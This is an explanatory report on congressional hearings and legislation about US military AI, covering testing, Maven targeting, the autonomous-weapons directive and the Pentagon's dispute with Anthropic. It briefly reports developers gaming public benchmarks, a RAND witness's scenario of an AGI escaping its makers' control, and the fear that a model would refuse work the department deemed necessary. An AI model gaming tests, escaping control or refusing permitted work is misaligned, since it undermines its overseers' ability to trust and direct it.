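Matheny named biological weapons twice at a 2023 hearing, once as something that kept him up at night. At a 2025 hearing, Jim Mitre, also of RAND, wanted tests of whether a model could help someone without expertise design a lethal and highly transmissible weapon. No member at either hearing asked about biological weapons.

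### Models that fail

Sankar told the senators in 2023 that AI models seem magical within their "sweet spot" and become "moronic" just outside it. He wanted experts to attack each model to find out where it failed, and its makers to keep testing it after every upgrade. His first recommendation, however, was to give AI to military users as early as possible and improve it from there. Early use is compatible with his call for testing if failures in the first uses would do little harm. Tadross made that condition explicit in 2025, when he recommended experiments in low-risk settings.

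Wang wanted every AI system to be tested against the Pentagon's ethics principles as a standard part of the department's purchasing. Representative Matt Gaetz asked him to help the House panel work out the core principles of such testing. In a one-sentence written reply, printed by the House Armed Services Committee, Wang named no principles but said he looked forward to working on a "comprehensive, risk-based" framework.

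At the 2025 hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen asked each witness how to write guardrails and benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, without stifling innovation. Tadross said models often score too well on public benchmarks because they have already been trained on the questions. Scale AI had therefore worked with the CDAO to build private tests that no model had been trained on. David Ferris of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, agreed that developers can game public tests and recommended custom ones with some human evaluation.

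Private tests solve the problem of memorized answers, but they make it harder for outsiders, including Congress, to judge whether a test is any good. A company that sells both AI systems and tests also has an interest in the result. Ferris said no when Rosen asked whether "audit", which usually implies a reviewer with no stake in the sale, would be a better word than "benchmark".

### Loss of human control

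At the 2023 House hearing, chairman Mike Gallagher opened with several hypotheses, including that machines might "go beyond our ability to control them". Khanna later mentioned that Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in five or six years. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Wang called the idea ill-defined and said that predictions about it often distracted from current technology. He supported his view by pointing out that models still had trouble with basic math, though they have since become much better at it. Kitchen and Mahmoudian thought Musk's date was too early, but Mahmoudian wanted more safety research in the meantime.

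Twenty months later Mitre made AGI the subject of his opening statement. He asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. He then set out five problems for national security:

1. One country might suddenly gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to strike back.
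2. Countries that adopt AGI well might gain power over those that don't, even if they didn't invent it.
3. AGI might teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons.
4. An AGI might escape its makers' control and act on its own across computer networks.
5. The race to build it might itself provoke a war, through miscalculation or a preemptive attack.

Mitre argued that AGI was plausible enough, and its consequences large enough, to justify planning, but he didn't claim that any of this was certain. Racing China may reduce the first danger on the list while increasing the fifth, which complicates the case for speed.

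Rounds replied that the United States couldn't slow down and asked how to proceed while keeping the dangers in mind. Mitre agreed that the country should stay ahead and said the government should follow the technology closely, experiment with military uses, and plan for emergencies, including a loss of control. Rounds then turned to Tadross to discuss unused military data.

The subject came up again when Rounds asked how closely people should supervise automated missile defenses. His question was mainly about what commanders choose to delegate, but Mitre used it to ask whether the Pentagon had kill switches and could cut off a model that was "breaking out of the box". Rosen remarked on the people who would suffer if computers made the choices, said she didn't expect an answer, and moved on to the energy use of data centers. The Senate Armed Services Committee lists only Rounds and Rosen as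 present. They had just met officials from Cyber Command, DARPA and the CDAO in a closed session, where they may have discussed the problem further.

### What suppliers and researchers asked for

Palantir, Scale AI and Shift5 all sell to the Pentagon. Scale AI's customers included the CDAO, the Army and the Air Force, and by 2025 it was building AI agents for military planners in the Pacific and Europe. Cohere sells to governments, and Ferris wanted the Pentagon to be able to buy more AI without competitive bidding. RAND doesn't sell AI, but it isn't financially independent of the Pentagon, because it runs federally funded research centers for the secretary of defense, the Army and the Air Force. Mahmoudian testified in a personal capacity.

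The suppliers mostly asked for faster purchasing, more spending, shared military data, and better tests, all of which would also bring them business. Lospinoso's top priority was cybersecurity for weapon systems, which Shift5 sells. The two RAND witnesses asked for measures such as licenses, reporting rules, and emergency plans, which would cost AI companies money, restrict them, or at least bring them no business.

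Opinions about the dangers did not divide neatly between companies and think tanks. Sankar said he would welcome regulation, and Lospinoso called it necessary, "unfortunately". Kitchen, who worked for a think tank, supported guardrails but warned Congress against making them a hurdle that the military had to clear before it could begin.

### What Congress wrote into law

The commission's influence on the law is the best documented. At the March 2021 hearing, subcommittee chairman Jim Langevin said that he and three colleagues had championed a package based on its early recommendations. The package produced 13 provisions in the act for fiscal 2021, most of them about the AI workforce. That act was already law when the commissioners presented their final report at the hearing, so the provisions came from their earlier proposals. Work described the JAIC's new reporting line, which the same act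 created, as a strong first step.

The act for fiscal 2024 set up a program to pay outsiders for finding flaws in AI models that the Pentagon is adopting. The program fits Sankar's advice in April 2023 to learn about models by trying to break them, but Congress could have thought of it without him, since software companies have long run such "bug bounties".

Two provisions of the act for fiscal 2026 address other dangers that the witnesses described. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI that covers data poisoning, tampering and insider threats. The Pentagon must then apply it to AI contractors through its purchasing rules or by similar means, much as Matheny had proposed in 2023. It must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast this requirement with a January 2026 memo in which Defense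 Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They expect Congress may have to press the department to take security seriously. The Pentagon owed Congress a progress report by June 16, 2026.

Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including AGI. The committee must forecast the technology, study what adversaries are doing, and propose ways to keep people making the appropriate decisions. Nine months before the act became law, Mitre told the Senate panel that the Pentagon was failing to look a few years ahead. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee. In 2021, the commission had proposed a steering committee led by the same two officials and a senior intelligence official. These similarities do not prove that Mitre's testimony or the commission's proposal influenced section 1535, and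 Basumallik and colleagues do not trace section 1535 or section 1513 to a hearing.

The Pentagon had to set up the steering committee by April 1, 2026. Basumallik and colleagues report that, as of June 30, no public document showed whether it had. The act gives the committee no staff or budget and requires only quarterly meetings. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans. The steering committee's report is due on January 31, 2027, a few weeks after the new Congress convenes.

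## Autonomous weapons, AI targeting and company limits on military use

At the House technology subcommittee's hearing of May 14, 2026, CDAO head Cameron Stanley said his office's software had played a large part in the war against Iran. He said the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of about one target every four minutes. "What once took days now takes seconds," he added, according to Rev's transcript.

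These are Stanley's own figures for a product he runs, and nobody at the hearing asked how he had arrived at them. "Enabled" could mean that Maven found many of the targets, or that officers used it mostly to view and coordinate targets that came from elsewhere. The speed claim is also unclear. In his written statement, Stanley repeated that targeting had gone from days to seconds, but also said that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East command's area had gone from weeks to hours. Seconds might be the time software takes to spot a vehicle in a video. If the whole process from detection to approval took seconds, it would involve very little human judgment.

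The written statement also says Maven has more than 50,000 users, from troops in the field to the president. It contains no error rate, no count of proposed targets that people rejected, and no estimate of civilian casualties. Stanley wrote that the question was no longer whether this way of fighting works but how to extend it to three million users. Under Lisa Porter's 2018 standard of numerical measures tied to a mission, anyone would have needed some of the missing figures before concluding that it works.

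### The gap Jacobs described

Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, does not sit on the subcommittee. She attended as a guest and spoke last, after the House had already called members to vote. Her argument about Directive 3000.09 went as follows:

1. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for appropriate human judgment, and it requires rigorous testing.
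2. It applies to individual weapon systems. Its extra reviews by senior officials, for weapons that work without human supervision, do not reach operational decisions beyond a single weapon.
3. Maven comes earlier in the chain. It helps to identify and classify objects and brings possible targets to officers' attention in large numbers.
4. Its output can therefore shape who gets killed, even though a person makes the final decision.

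Suppose that software labels a bus as a missile launcher, an officer accepts the label, and a pilot destroys the bus with an ordinary guided bomb. The bomb worked as designed and a person chose to drop it. The directive's rules for weapons would not have caught the mistake, because it was in the list of targets.

Jacobs asked Stanley which policy ensures human responsibility in such cases. He answered that various policies on lethal force, all older than the Pentagon's use of AI, make operational commanders responsible. She then asked why there was no equivalent of the directive for AI in operational decisions. Stanley said the decision process was already robust and varied by operation and region, and that his office viewed AI "as any other technology". He deferred to the Pentagon's policy office on particular policies.

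Stanley has a point about responsibility, since a commander who orders an unlawful strike can't escape blame by pointing to a computer. But assigning blame doesn't establish how much an officer should check a machine's suggestion before acting on it. The people who wrote rules before AI could assume that analysts had looked at the evidence themselves. He named no policy that sets a minimum check when software examines the evidence instead.

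His answers on civilian harm were less consistent. When Jacobs asked how the Pentagon builds civilian protection into the design and testing of targeting tools, Stanley said this was "not the responsibility of R&E", the research and engineering office that includes the CDAO. She asked whether his staff considered the risk at all when choosing tools. "Every day, Congresswoman," he said. He said that AI and people both make mistakes, but that together they make better and faster decisions, which limits collateral damage.

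That may be true of Maven. But officers working at great speed may also come to approve whatever the software proposes, in which case the pairing adds speed without correcting the software's errors. A trial could compare officers who use Maven with officers who don't, on cases where the right answer is known, but Stanley didn't cite one. The assessment framework that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 act might eventually produce such evidence.

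Jacobs also asked Emil Michael whether the department was considering changes that would weaken the directive. Michael said the directive belonged to another office, that policies were always evolving, and that he was "not involved in any change right now".

### Updating the directive

Five days later Michael told the Senate emerging-threats subcommittee that the directive "absolutely needs updating". The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since he could favor a revision without working on one, but the second was much more candid.

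Joni Ernst, the panel's chair, had asked about the Pentagon's plan to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in fiscal 2027, more than 240 times as much. The group coordinates work on drones and similar systems. Ernst said the department was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had planned for, and she asked whether it had formally reviewed its rules. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, Michael doesn't say whether it had. He said the policy office would lead the revision and that he expected the rules to change more often.

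Michael based his case on what enemies can now do and what the Pentagon learned in Iran. He wanted machines that find and destroy naval mines by themselves. He also described a space-based interceptor, part of the Golden Dome missile defense, that would have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it released decoys. Both examples support his case because a person may be too slow to help and the target is a mine or a missile, but they are a poor guide to a system like Maven, whose users may be deciding whether a building has people in it. Michael did say that different kinds of autonomy carry different risks and that policy must account for them.

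Everyone in these exchanges could support "updating" the directive while wanting conflicting things. Michael wanted room to field more autonomous weapons. Jacobs feared that a revision would loosen the reviews, and wanted equivalent protection for decisions the directive doesn't cover. Ernst wanted rules that kept up with the spending, and worried that oversight would be mistaken for opposition.

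Military doctrine, the shared guidance on how units should fight, also lagged. At the House hearing, Representative Eugene Vindman read from an article in which David Petraeus, the retired general, wrote that there was no joint doctrine for autonomous formations. Owen West of the Defense Innovation Unit agreed that the military needed one and said that work had begun. He said that the budget request for autonomous systems, some $54 billion, included money for doctrine and training.

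### Slotkin's case for legal limits

Elissa Slotkin, the Senate panel's ranking member, wanted Congress to set limits itself. She told Michael that she had introduced a bill that would require people to take part in life-and-death decisions, allow only a person to decide to launch nuclear weapons, and bar the military from using AI for domestic surveillance. The nuclear limit resembles a declaration that the National Security Commission on AI proposed in 2021.

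She summarized the first limit by saying that a human being should be "in the conversation". That is a weak requirement if taken literally, because an officer who glances at a screen and presses a button would meet it, as did the officer in the bus example. The bill's effect would depend on how it defined human involvement and whether that included choosing targets as well as firing.

Slotkin asked how the United States could keep its values and still beat China, which has no such limits. Michael talked about computer chips, electricity, investment and the theft of American models. He didn't say which limits he would accept, and her time ran out.

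Slotkin returned to the subject in the second round. She said that nuclear weapons had come out of a government program, which Congress had overseen closely. Private companies now lead in AI, and she did not think a company should decide the rules, so Congress had to supply "left and right limits". She added that Americans had not waited to trust the Soviet Union before discussing arms control. The comparison has a weakness, because inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can check what software is allowed to do. But Slotkin's bill doesn't need China's agreement, because it would restrict only the US military, and she defends it more on American values than on any hope that China would reciprocate.

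### The contract with Anthropic

By then Anthropic had tried to limit the military's use of its AI model Claude, which was running on classified systems. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier. Months of negotiation had failed because Anthropic would not remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

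Michael described a much longer set of restrictions to the senators. Senator Gary Peters had asked why the Pentagon would take a leading AI company "off the table". Michael replied that the contract prohibited the military from using Claude for:

- managing a battle
- developing weapons
- directing interceptions, as in the Golden Dome example
- targeting military infrastructure, even an enemy's during a war

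He added that Anthropic could shut off the system if it disliked how the military used it. Peters pointed out that these restrictions had not been public. Michael said he was reading from the contract, but that it was covered by nondisclosure agreements. He promised to get Peters a copy if the lawyers allowed it, and said Anthropic could give permission at any time.

The two accounts barely overlap. Michael's list doesn't include surveillance, and interception is the only item on it that comes close to what most people would call an autonomous weapon. Both accounts could still be accurate, because Michael was describing the contract in force, while Anthropic's public position concerned the restrictions it refused to give up. The contract and each side's last offer would show whether Anthropic had offered to drop the other restrictions, in which case Michael's list explains very little about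 why the talks failed. Otherwise, Anthropic's account leaves out a large part of the dispute.

Michael argued more broadly that Anthropic's contract terms and its response to the raid on Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, suggested the military could not rely on the company. He objected that Anthropic had asked whether the military had used its software inappropriately in the raid. He also said the Pentagon wanted to use AI for every lawful purpose and that seven of the eight companies it dealt with had agreed, naming OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia, Reflection AI and Google.

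Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, asked when the other companies had signed. Michael said they had all signed after the break with Anthropic. Kelly asked whether they had seen what happened and understood what they had to accept. "Absolutely no," Michael said, then conceded that one, OpenAI, might have. He said the others had their own lawyers review the terms. Their agreement shows that large companies could accept the Pentagon's terms. It is weaker evidence that they thought the terms wise, since they had just watched the government punish a competitor for refusing.

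### Kelly's dilemma

Kelly's main challenge began with Section 3252 of Title 10, one of the two statutes Hegseth used. It concerns the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Yet American troops had been using Claude in the war with Iran since the first strikes on February 28. Kelly cited the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, who had told the Senate on March 24 that this use was "active". The Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove the software.

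Kelly asked why troops should keep Claude any longer if it could fail in the middle of a fight, and why, if it was safe enough for them to keep, an American company should be labeled under a law Congress had written for foreign spies.

Michael answered the first part by saying that the Pentagon had stopped all updates from Anthropic and the cloud provider had frozen access to the code, so nobody could change the model in mid-battle. Kelly replied that in that case the frozen code posed no danger. Michael said it might, because the company's restrictions could be built into it, and that the military was therefore avoiding uses that might trigger a refusal.

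Michael's position is coherent, since a frozen model is tolerable for a few months in limited jobs but a poor foundation for the larger ones he had in mind. He told Kelly that the department's use of AI was still "very nascent". But he was describing a supplier whose product and terms no longer suited the customer. The ordinary remedy is to buy from another supplier, and he was already doing so. No senator asked him what Claude had been doing in combat operations against Iran if the contract, as he described it, forbade battle management and the targeting of military infrastructure.

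Slotkin thought it strange to exclude Anthropic, whose new model Mythos had impressed senators with its cybersecurity abilities, while letting China buy advanced Nvidia chips. She asked the Army, Navy and Air Force witnesses whether they used Claude on classified systems and what it would cost to remove it by August. The Army's Chris Manning knew of some use. The Navy's witness could not confirm any, and the Air Force's said her service was still identifying where it had Claude. None had a cost estimate, and Slotkin reminded them that they were there to request money.

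Michael's best answer to the loss of Mythos was that AI model rankings change every few months and that the Pentagon needed several suppliers in any case. Ernst defended him but partly blamed the department, saying it should have questioned Anthropic's terms when it negotiated the contracts.

### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately and got opposite results. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's views. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that Lin also found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order by Hegseth that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

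On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act rather than the statute Kelly had quoted. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from doing work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Michael had told the senators something similar. Freezing the code prevents such manipulation only as long as the Pentagon is willing to use an old model.

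The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work, so Anthropic's victory in California has changed little for the military. On October 13 the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat, much as Kelly had argued about section 3252. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast. Even a win for Anthropic would settle only how the government may treat a supplier, and would leave open what the military may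 do with AI it buys from anyone else.

### The directive in the fiscal 2027 bills

The House subcommittee took up the directive in section 1513 of its mark for the fiscal 2027 defense bill. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act, on AI security, is unrelated. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the full committee approved its bill late on June 4, after heated debates about the Iran war and other matters.

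The House bill would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. This would help close the gap Jacobs described, since planners choose targets well before anyone fires a weapon, but how much it helped would depend on the Pentagon's wording. The department could require officers to check the evidence behind each target that software proposes, or it could just extend the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to planning and leave commanders to decide what is appropriate. The order would not by itself stop the Pentagon from loosening the rules for weapons in the same revision, a change that Jacobs feared and that Michael, judging by his examples, seemed to favor.

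The statutory limits Slotkin proposed would bind the Pentagon more firmly than a directive it can rewrite. They would also be harder to change, and a badly drafted ban could cover mine-hunting machines and missile interceptors, which few members object to.

The Senate committee's text dates from June 10. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Both chambers therefore had proposals on the subject within a month of the hearings.

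The evidence doesn't support crediting Jacobs with the House provision. She was a guest of the subcommittee whose mark contained section 1513. The subcommittee's staff had less than three weeks after she spoke to finish the mark before the full committee met, and they may well have drafted the section before she spoke. Davies had also already testified in March about AI in the Iran war. The same caution applies to crediting Slotkin and Ernst with the Senate text, although they sit on the committee that wrote it.

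None of this was law by mid-October. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were then comparing H.R. 8800, which the full House had passed, with S. 4784, which had cleared only committee in the Senate. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include robust limits in the act. If the two chambers don't pass a common text before this Congress ends in early January, both bills will die and the new Democratic majorities will have to start again.
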